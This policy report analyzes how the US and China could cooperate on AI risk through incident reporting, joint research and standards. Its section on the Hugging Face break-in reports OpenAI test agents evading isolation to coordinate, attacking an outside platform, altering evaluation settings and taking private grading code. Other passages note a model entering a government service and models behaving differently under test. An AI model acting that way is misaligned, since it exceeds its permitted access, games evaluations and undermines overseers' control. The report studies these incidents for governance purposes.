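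Staffing undermined the May 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the talks as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The same mismatch would be worse in an incident channel, because an engineer's urgent question about a model's behavior would reach a diplomat who may not be able to answer it.

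At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safeguards, but also that Trump said the two sides had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. A channel for "SI incidents" needs such a definition. When Bessent listed the results afterward in the interview AsiaOne carried, he mentioned human involvement in military decisions but not incident alerts.

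It is unclear whether the summit was the promised November exchange or whether officials were to meet separately. By December 5, the two governments had not written a duty to report, and neither had announced a threshold, a deadline or a contact point. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24, proposed that the dialogue move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could prevent more harm than reports after the fact, but a duty to report is easier to write.

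### The break-in at Hugging Face under each template

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. By OpenAI's account, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers on July 19, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

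Suppose the United States had owed other countries a report under rules copied from each template.

| Rules modeled on | Does the incident qualify? | Who hears of it first |
|---|---|---|
| The nuclear convention | Only if its effects had crossed a border, or might have | Affected countries and an international agency, at once |
| The health regulations | Probably | An international agency, within 24 hours of the American assessment |
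| Annex 13 | Yes, at least as a serious incident | An international agency, but probably no foreign government |

Under the nuclear rules, the duty to report an incident depends largely on where it could cause harm. Both companies are based in the United States, so American officials could have treated the break-in as a domestic matter. But Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, and people in many countries download them. If the agents could have altered those files, the incident might have harmed users abroad, and the United States would have had to report it. Someone would have had to check what the agents could reach before anyone knew whether the duty applied, which is hard to reconcile with an obligation to report at once.

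The four health questions are easier to apply. An attack by hundreds of cooperating AI agents was plainly unusual, so one more yes would be enough to require notification. Officials could reasonably find a risk of international spread, for the reason just given, or expect other countries to restrict OpenAI's products. They could also answer no to both and judge the damage minor, in which case notification would not be required. Even then, an agency with WHO's powers could still have asked the US government about the incident as soon as it heard of it from Hugging Face or the press.

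Under rules modeled on Annex 13, China would have learned the least in the first days. The incident happened in the United States, which had also designed, built and operated the agents, so no other government would have had a right to be notified or to take part in the investigation. Over the following months, China would have learned the most under these rules, because investigators would have published what failed and how to fix it. METR's report provided some of this information, but no international rule required it.

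A less dramatic case fits the aviation model better. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes. The operator and the victim were in different countries. Under aviation rules, Australia would have led the investigation and an American representative would have joined it. Under the nuclear rules, the United States would have had to decide whether the intrusion mattered for Australia's safety, and could have decided it did not.

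The EU's code of practice would probably give OpenAI five days to report the Hugging Face break-in, if the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the duty covers models under internal testing. The US–China channel would not have required any notification, even if it had existed in July. An administration that did not regard the break-in as a national security threat would have had no reason to use it.

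### Why governments and companies hide incidents

Countries often suffer for reporting incidents honestly. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government told WHO at once. Within days, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating elsewhere. Under the health regulations, such restrictions should rest on scientific evidence, but nobody enforces that rule.

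Such reactions raise the gain from cheating, and so the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose that news of an incident costs a country 10, in arbitrary units, because others restrict its products or exploit its embarrassment. If the country hides the incident, there is a 30 percent chance that others find out, and it then pays the 10 plus a penalty for the concealment. Reporting is the better choice only if

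0.3 × (10 + penalty) ≥ 10

which requires a penalty of more than 23. If other countries reacted half as harshly to the incident itself, a penalty of about 12 would do. If the chance of discovery rose to 80 percent, a penalty of 2.5 would do. Rivals who cannot punish each other much should therefore work on the other two numbers.

AI incidents vary greatly in how likely outsiders are to discover them. A company whose computers are attacked may notice and complain. When agents interfere with their own developer's computers, as OpenAI's did on July 19, outsiders depend on the developer, its employees or an evaluator with access to report it. This second kind of incident may be the better warning that a developer is losing control.

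Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet about incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Because of such lawsuits, lawyers will advise companies to write down less. Criminals can also learn of a weakness from a detailed report before anyone has fixed it.

Governments cannot keep a promise to notify each other of AI incidents if companies don't report incidents to them. Lim and Kok noted that the American proposal left out the private sector. A domestic reporting law would fill part of the gap. California passed one in 2025 that gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to state officials, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A state senator, Jerry McNerney, told Yuyuan Tantian that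 California could try out cooperation with China while the federal government moved more slowly. California cannot make treaties, but its officials may have the information the federal government would need to notify other countries.

American aviation has one way to reduce the fear of punishment. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the regulator, which could suspend their licenses. AI companies might also report near-misses more freely to a body that cannot fine them. The protection has to exclude deliberate and criminal acts, or companies could use a prompt report to escape responsibility for recklessness.

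The same idea is harder to use between rivals, because American officials would guess which Chinese company had lost control of a model even if a report left out the name. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries start by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. They could also split the duty into two reports. Within hours, a government would send a short alert saying that there had been an accident, not an attack, and listing the foreign systems that might be in danger. Weeks later, after repairs, it would send a technical account with secrets removed. The alert would reveal little that a government would want to hide, but the other side would have to believe it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the proposed mechanism is easily within reach and mainly doubts that the two governments would use it well. Lim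 and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts to tell them it was a mistake.

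## Joint scientific work between rival states

Rival governments can also study a danger together before anything goes wrong. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives several reasons why they do. Some dangers cross borders, so neither side can manage them alone. Shared technical procedures make each side more predictable to the other. Some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than one country wants to spend. And a country that leads in a technology may want its rival to handle that technology more safely. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

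Rival states also cooperate for prestige, since a joint mission presents a country as its rival's technical equal. Another motive is access, because scientists who work side by side learn how capable the other side is. Each side gives up little if the subject gives neither a military advantage, but work on such a harmless subject may also do little to reduce the danger.

### Research that prepared an agreement

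During the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from 67 countries measured the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and the Earth's magnetic field under a common plan. They sent their results to data centers in the United States, the Soviet Union and elsewhere, so neither superpower had sole control of the data. The superpowers still competed. Both launched their first satellites as contributions to the year, and Sputnik started the space race.

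Twelve countries did research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Seven of them claimed territory there, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The countries informally agreed that their research activities would not strengthen or weaken anyone's claim. In 1958, when it was clear that the Soviet Union meant to keep its stations, President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 made the informal understanding about claims legally binding. It also reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, banned nuclear explosions there, and let the parties' observers enter any station at any time. The research determined which countries took part in the treaty and let them test a way of handling territorial claims, their hardest question. They readily agreed to disarm because no armed force had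 much use for Antarctica, not because of the research.

Seismologists worked together on detecting nuclear tests, a subject that mattered far more to the military. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide network to tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. The group had no mandate to discuss whether states should stop testing, and it kept meeting through years when nobody was negotiating a ban. In 1984 it tried out its procedures with stations in more than 30 countries. The Soviet Union would at first share only measurements taken from its recordings. It agreed to exchange the recordings themselves in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. By 1995 the group was running a prototype of the whole system, and negotiators built on it when they wrote the monitoring rules of the 1996 test ban treaty.

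The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment dealt with a narrower dispute. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. American officials wanted to measure explosions with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable is crushed shows the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismometers. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Two years later the governments signed a protocol that allowed both methods and provided for filters to stop the cable from picking up signals that could reveal the bomb's design. The 1974 treaty then came into force.

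Private scientists had gone first. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and installed seismometers near the test site in Kazakhstan, something the American government had never been able to do.

Both seismic projects addressed a technical obstacle to an agreement between governments. But Gorbachev's reforms could explain both the Soviet openness and the agreements that followed, and the Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades before a ban was ready to sign. Joint research probably did little to create the political opening, but it allowed governments to act quickly once the opening came.

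### Research that left the rivalry as it was

In July 1975 an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit, and their crews visited each other for two days. Earlier docking systems had an active half and a passive half, but for reasons of prestige the engineers designed one in which either craft could play either part. The Soviet Union showed the American astronauts a launch site that it had long kept secret. Plans to dock an American shuttle with a Soviet space station were dropped as relations worsened, and the next joint docking took place in 1995. The mission was mainly symbolic, though later versions of its docking system were used on the shuttle and the International Space Station. The mission did nothing to help the superpowers limit weapons in space, and talks on anti-satellite weapons, which began three years later, failed.

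The United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox, but their cooperation did not lead to arms control. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led WHO's intensified effort from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and laboratories later gave up or destroyed their samples, leaving one collection in each superpower. The campaign succeeded because both countries wanted the disease gone and neither had to give up a weapon.

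The Soviet military was meanwhile developing smallpox as a weapon. Its scientists favored a strain taken from a patient in India in 1967. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating. The joint eradication campaign saved millions of lives, but the doctors in it could not tell from their work whether the other government was honoring the Biological Weapons Convention.

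### Which AI research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues judge four areas of AI safety research by what could go wrong if rivals worked on them together. The work might advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. Within the first risk, they distinguish research that makes every country's models more powerful from research that mainly helps a rival catch up, because the two raise different worries.

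| Area | Advancing capabilities | Leaking secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Low for most methods, which only confirm what a developer has already stated | Some: details of chips and of data center security | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Low: they write down what both sides already know | Low, if they avoid military subjects | Little direct harm, though states may bend the rules to their own advantage |
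| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters and software | Moderate: tools for safety research can speed up other research | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Misuse of the computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations of models | Some: techniques that draw out a model's best performance can also improve it | High for tests of hacking or weapons skills | High if partners get access to each other's models |

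Verification methods are well suited to joint work. A technique for measuring how much computing power a company used in training, for example, does not make the resulting model any better, and developing it jointly gives both sides a reason to trust it. The remaining problem is that a partner could plant a weakness in the technique and exploit it later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people who find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors whose resolution the parties had agreed in advance.

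In an AI version of the 1988 experiment, each country could run an agreed training job in one of its own data centers while the other tried to estimate how much computing power the job used, with instruments both had inspected. The test would show whether the method worked before either government had to accept a limit.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy). They pose little risk because they contain little that is new, but that may also make them shallow. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately exclude the benefits of each area from their ranking, so it shows where cooperation is safest, not where it would reduce danger most. Testing models for weapons skills scores poorly on their criteria, but a government worried about biological attacks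 may still want its rival to do it well.

### Where American and Chinese policies overlap

A subject also has to interest both governments. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, official standards and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or kind of rule discussed. Two authors then graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

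| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, opaque models, systems that fail in unusual conditions | Testing, outside audits, registration of models, labels on AI-generated content |
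| Weak | Privacy | Liability, disclosure, limits on data and computing power |

China and the United States agree most strongly on ordinary product safety. On dangerous capabilities, they have sometimes used similar words for different concerns. A Chinese set of safety tests grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A draft Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference.

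Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI away from criminals and terrorists. Governments can agree on which dangers to test for, and on what results should alarm them, without exchanging the tests, so this recommendation can be consistent with the low rating that Bucknall and colleagues give joint evaluations. As a topic for standards bodies, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend the safety of commercial products, which neither side regards as a military secret.

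These grades are dated, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and many of the American passages came from the Biden order, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers also acknowledge that the subjects the two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing. Their categories omit ways of checking another government's compliance, perhaps because governments seldom write about this for a domestic audience. Bucknall and colleagues rate that subject among the safest.

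### Shared assessments of AI

Two international efforts now assess the evidence on AI. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to create at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. It covers the risks of the most capable general-purpose models and makes no policy recommendations. China nominated a member of its advisory panel, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, although many American researchers and companies contributed to it.

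The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess only non-military AI. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China asked the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core issue. IISD, which follows UN negotiations, listed two Americans and one Russian among the nominees.

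The panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel presented the report that July at a UN dialogue in Geneva. Brookings noted that the United States took part in the dialogue at working level.

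On September 21, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the panel published an assessment of the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the panel's finding that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable. The assessment gave Chinese officials an account of the incident from a source other than the American government or OpenAI.

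The panel can work this fast because governments do not approve its findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts it with the climate panel, whose assessments take six to seven years and whose summaries governments must approve. Approval is slow, but it makes the results harder for governments to disown. The AI panel's short briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies, which gives the panel inside knowledge but also exposes it to suspicion.

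Other disputes have also affected support for the panel. In November 2026, a UN committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, Russia had drafted the resolution, which expressed support for the panel. The European Union had welcomed the panel in February, so it was probably not objecting to the science.

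### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials can meet without committing their governments, an arrangement diplomats call Track II. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. Participants called for coordinated action on AI risks after a meeting at Ditchley Park in England. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, they singled out research on verification.

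Other groups concentrate on law or security. Yale Law School runs a dialogue with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security, which began well before the two governments' own AI talks in 2024.

Scientists at such meetings can raise ideas that officials could not, and the meetings continue when official talks stop. Their statements are not binding, however, and foreign participants can rarely tell whether a Chinese professor who signs a list of red lines has influence with the leadership. The American seismologists of 1986 brought home recordings that anyone could check, whereas AI scientists have so far produced mostly statements. A jointly tested verification method would be closer to what the seismologists achieved.

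### Whether joint work helps a rival

The most common objection to joint safety research is that it also teaches a rival to build better AI. For example, training a model on human judgments of its answers was a safety technique that also made chatbots far more useful. This suspicion has ended joint work between American and Chinese scientists before. In the 1990s, the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. The exchange stopped after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

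The objection is weaker if the rival would have learned the technique anyway, but so is the case for sharing. Suppose that sharing a technique benefits the United States by 4 arbitrary units, because it makes Chinese models safer, but harms it by 6, because it helps Chinese companies catch up. Sharing looks like a mistake. If there is a 50 percent chance that Chinese researchers would soon have found the technique themselves, the expected benefit falls to 2 and the expected harm to 3, so sharing is still a mistake. Both fall by half because sharing makes no difference if China would find the technique anyway. The United States does better to choose techniques that improve safety a lot relative to capability, which the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues are meant to identify.

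Knowledge also flows in both directions between the United States and China. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and the laboratory's first director later founded a Chinese AI company. In 2015 a team at the laboratory invented a way to train much deeper neural networks, which advanced the field. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most papers by these researchers have no foreign co-author.

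Former American officials argue instead that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That argument may persuade Congress, but it could also alarm Beijing. Talks about methods are easier to defend in both capitals than talks about particular models.

### Whether study replaces restraint

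A government can also support joint research to look responsible while carrying on as before. The nuclear powers carried out hundreds of tests while the Group of Scientific Experts perfected its monitoring network, and an official who opposed a ban could always say that monitoring needed more work. Delay may do more harm with AI. The UN panel warns that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The seismologists had twenty years to do their work, but findings about AI can go out of date within months. The February 2026 safety report found that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks, and that was out of date before the year ended.

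Defenders of joint research can answer that without the seismologists, the nuclear powers would have kept testing anyway and a later ban would have lacked a monitoring system. That answer is convincing for research on verification, which any serious limit on AI would need. It is weaker for general assessments, because governments can welcome a report every year without deciding anything. Governments could make delay harder by agreeing in advance which test results would oblige them to meet and consider a limit. Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report has the power to call such a meeting.

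## Technical standards and the bodies that set them

A method that scientists have jointly tested can become a technical standard if engineers and regulators everywhere adopt it. A standard that makes products work together solves a coordination problem, so governments seldom have to enforce it.

### Why some standards need little enforcement

A technical standard can spread without a treaty once a few large companies have adopted it, because the case for joining gets stronger as more companies join. A shipping container with unusual corner fittings, for example, won't lock onto other companies' ships, trucks and cranes. Suppose a company gains 1 unit from each other company whose equipment fits its own, and would save 5 units by building to a cheaper, incompatible design. Choosing the cheaper design would leave it 2 units better off if three other companies use the common design, but 15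 units worse off if twenty do.

A safety standard is different when it costs money and mostly protects other people. Suppose a safety check costs a company 5 and its customers can't tell whether it was done. The company saves 5 by skipping the check, no matter how many competitors carry it out, and can undercut them on price. To change that, somebody has to make the company lose more than 5 for skipping it, for instance by refusing to let its product into a market, as happens in civil aviation.

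### How countries set aviation standards

Governments negotiated the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in late 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member countries. The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, so other countries developed the rules for a quarter of a century without one of the world's main aircraft builders.

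A standard goes through five steps.

1. A member country or an ICAO body proposes it. Many ideas come from the recommendations of accident investigators, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
2. Experts from governments and industry draft the text. The 19 specialists of ICAO's Air Navigation Commission review it, and member countries comment.
3. ICAO's Council, on which 36 countries sit, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote, as the Polish aviation authority ULC describes the process.
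4. The standard takes effect unless a majority of member countries object.
5. Each country writes the standard into its own rules or tells ICAO how its rules will differ.

The whole process typically takes about two years, and ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

The fifth step lets any country depart from any standard by giving notice. The convention doesn't fine a country for low standards, but it lets other members keep that country's aircraft out. Under the convention's text, reproduced by the legal database PacLII, countries must recognize each other's certificates for aircraft and crews only if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum. An aircraft that fell short when it was certified must carry a list of its shortcomings and needs permission from every country it enters.

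### Audits and the threat of losing a market

For decades, few governments checked whether others applied the standards they had accepted. In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to assess foreign aviation authorities. It rates a country's ability to oversee its airlines rather than the airlines themselves. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight things assessors examine, including the country's aviation law, the training of its inspectors, and whether it fixes the problems they find.

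The FAA gives a Category 1 rating to countries that meet ICAO standards, and their airlines may apply for new routes to the United States. Airlines from Category 2 countries cannot add any. When the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes, but only their American competitors could add new ones. Mexico rewrote its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023.

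The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities examined. By 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA called "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness" (Federal Register, 2022). That comparison overstates the program's effectiveness, because the rated countries are mostly those with a reason to pass. Under the policy announced in the same notice, the FAA drops a country from the list after two years without flights to the United States, partnerships with American airlines or technical help from the FAA. It assesses an unrated country only after one of that country's airlines applies to fly to the United States or partner with an American airline.

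ICAO's audits cover countries whether or not they have flights to America, and the results are less impressive. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives the audited countries an average score of 68.67 percent for putting the required oversight in place, and only 56.05 percent for accident investigation. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* puts the 2025 average at 69 percent and lists resolving known safety problems and keeping enough qualified staff among the weakest areas. The two programs are hard to compare because they measure different things, and countries with flights to America tend to be richer and better able to pay inspectors. Mexico's case is better evidence that market access matters, because the same country changed its law while it was shut out of new routes.

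Publicity may also help, since ICAO publishes each country's scores. Nigeria's score rose from 70.23 to 91.45 percent in 2026, Omobola reported in the Nigerian newspaper *Vanguard*.

Regulators in large markets also check one another's decisions. China's regulators accepted American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX only as long as they had confidence in the FAA. After the model's second crash, in March 2019, China grounded it two days before the United States did. U.S. airlines resumed flights with it at the end of 2020, but Chinese airlines waited until January 2023.

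### Ships and banks

Shipping has similar institutions, but for a long time their effect was weaker. A ship must obey the safety rules of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose the flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage, most of it owned elsewhere. Registries earn fees from shipowners, so a strict registry may lose customers to a more lenient one. Nearly every flag country has accepted the main international safety conventions, but enforcement has varied enormously.

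In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in port. The International Maritime Organization, which sets the standards, cannot punish anyone, but ports can refuse or detain a ship, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out. Ships from a country that falls out of compliance may face this in many ports at once. Port inspections did for shipping roughly what the American ratings did for aviation. They don't affect ships that avoid strict ports. Many tankers carrying Russian and Iranian oil in defiance of sanctions avoid these ports, and some fly the flags of countries that never registered them.

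A standard can be widely adopted and still measure the wrong thing, as happened in banking. In 1988 regulators from the main financial centers, meeting in Basel, agreed that international banks must hold capital (money that can absorb losses) worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries adopted some version of the rule. A 2004 revision let large banks estimate the risks with their own models. In mid-2007 the British regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The bank concluded that it had more capital than it needed and announced a higher dividend. That September its depositors lined up to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock had depended on short-term borrowing, a danger that the capital rule did not measure.

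AI companies mostly test their own models too. A standard that relied on their results could have the same flaw, with every company passing a test that misses the main danger.

### Standards for AI so far

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. *AI Certification* (2021) had found that no program certified companies' AI development processes, and had suggested that ISO's early work might lead to one. Under the standard, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep reviewing how it manages them. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a certified company could release one that is very good at hacking. But American and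 Chinese members both sit on the committee that wrote it, so ISO is one of the few places where the two countries already draft AI rules together.

Governments have a separate group for testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

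The network's first joint test shows how basic its early work had to be. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public sets of questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says each team recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be. The teams then discussed how these choices had affected their results. Without such records, two governments could get different scores for the same model and not know why.

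A later exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by early 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should state in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check transcripts for errors and report uncertainty. They had not agreed on which measurements matter most, how much to publish about tests of dangerous skills, or how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and software, rather than the model alone. They also disagreed about whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

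The network completed its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in mid-2026. It advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. It builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helps keep the US government involved but could lead the Chinese government to see it as an American standard.

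The US government wants to discuss testing with China directly. On November 10, 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remarks and added that President Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. In Chinese, Phoenix Television's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" in talks with China during APEC* (2026) translated "best practices" with a word closer to "norms" or "specifications", which sounds more binding. Bessent's summary of the Shenzhen summit ten days later, as AsiaOne reported it, did not mention testing.

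The two governments also favor different forums. The China-based World Internet Conference wants widely accepted AI standards "at the earliest opportunity" under a framework centered on the United Nations. The United States voted against the scientific panel on AI there. A bilateral exchange or more work through ISO would avoid this dispute.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose to copy aviation's method of enforcement. An International AI Organization would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators uphold them. It would certify countries, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Members would then do two things:

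- ban imports of products whose supply chain includes AI from uncertified countries
- refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs for AI to those countries.

A country would have to adopt both measures to be certified itself. Governments are normally tempted to leave enforcement to others and keep trading with the offender. Under this proposal, a government that kept trading would lose its own certificate, and enforcement would end only if several governments abandoned it together.

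Leaving oversight of the companies to national regulators also protects secrets, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. A version of this arrangement already exists in aviation, where American officials assess China's regulator. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists China in Category 1.

Another advantage of certifying countries over checking products at the border is that certification can cover dangers that arise before there is a product. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. No import rule would have applied to that test, but certification could have required a country to show that its regulator supervised such tests.

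The trade penalty is less convincing between the United States and China. An airliner has to land somewhere, but anyone can download a published model, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The two countries also have little AI trade left to withhold from each other. The leading American chatbots are not officially available in China, and Washington already restricts chip exports. By Bessent's account, Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can still buy under license, so a promise of more might not persuade Beijing to accept foreign audits of its regulators.

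The penalty could work better in third countries, where American and Chinese companies compete for customers. If the European Union, India and Japan all admitted only AI from certified countries, companies from both the United States and China would risk losing customers. But those governments would have to be willing to give up the best available models, and neither Washington nor Beijing would easily accept being refused certification if the other had a part in the decision. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of aligned countries and expanding. The international aviation system reached the Soviet Union that way, but it took 26 years.

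The 2023 proposal also assumed that the leading countries would soon require licenses for advanced AI or something similar. An international body cannot certify national rules that don't exist, and Trump's reluctance to adopt guardrails makes such rules harder to count on in the United States.

### Whether AI testing is ready for standards

Aviation standards rest on engineering whose failures investigators can usually explain, but researchers can explain few failures of frontier AI. When a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack that ability or the tester may have prompted it poorly. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. If governments wrote today's tests into a binding standard, companies might train their models to pass and learn little about how the models behave outside the tests.

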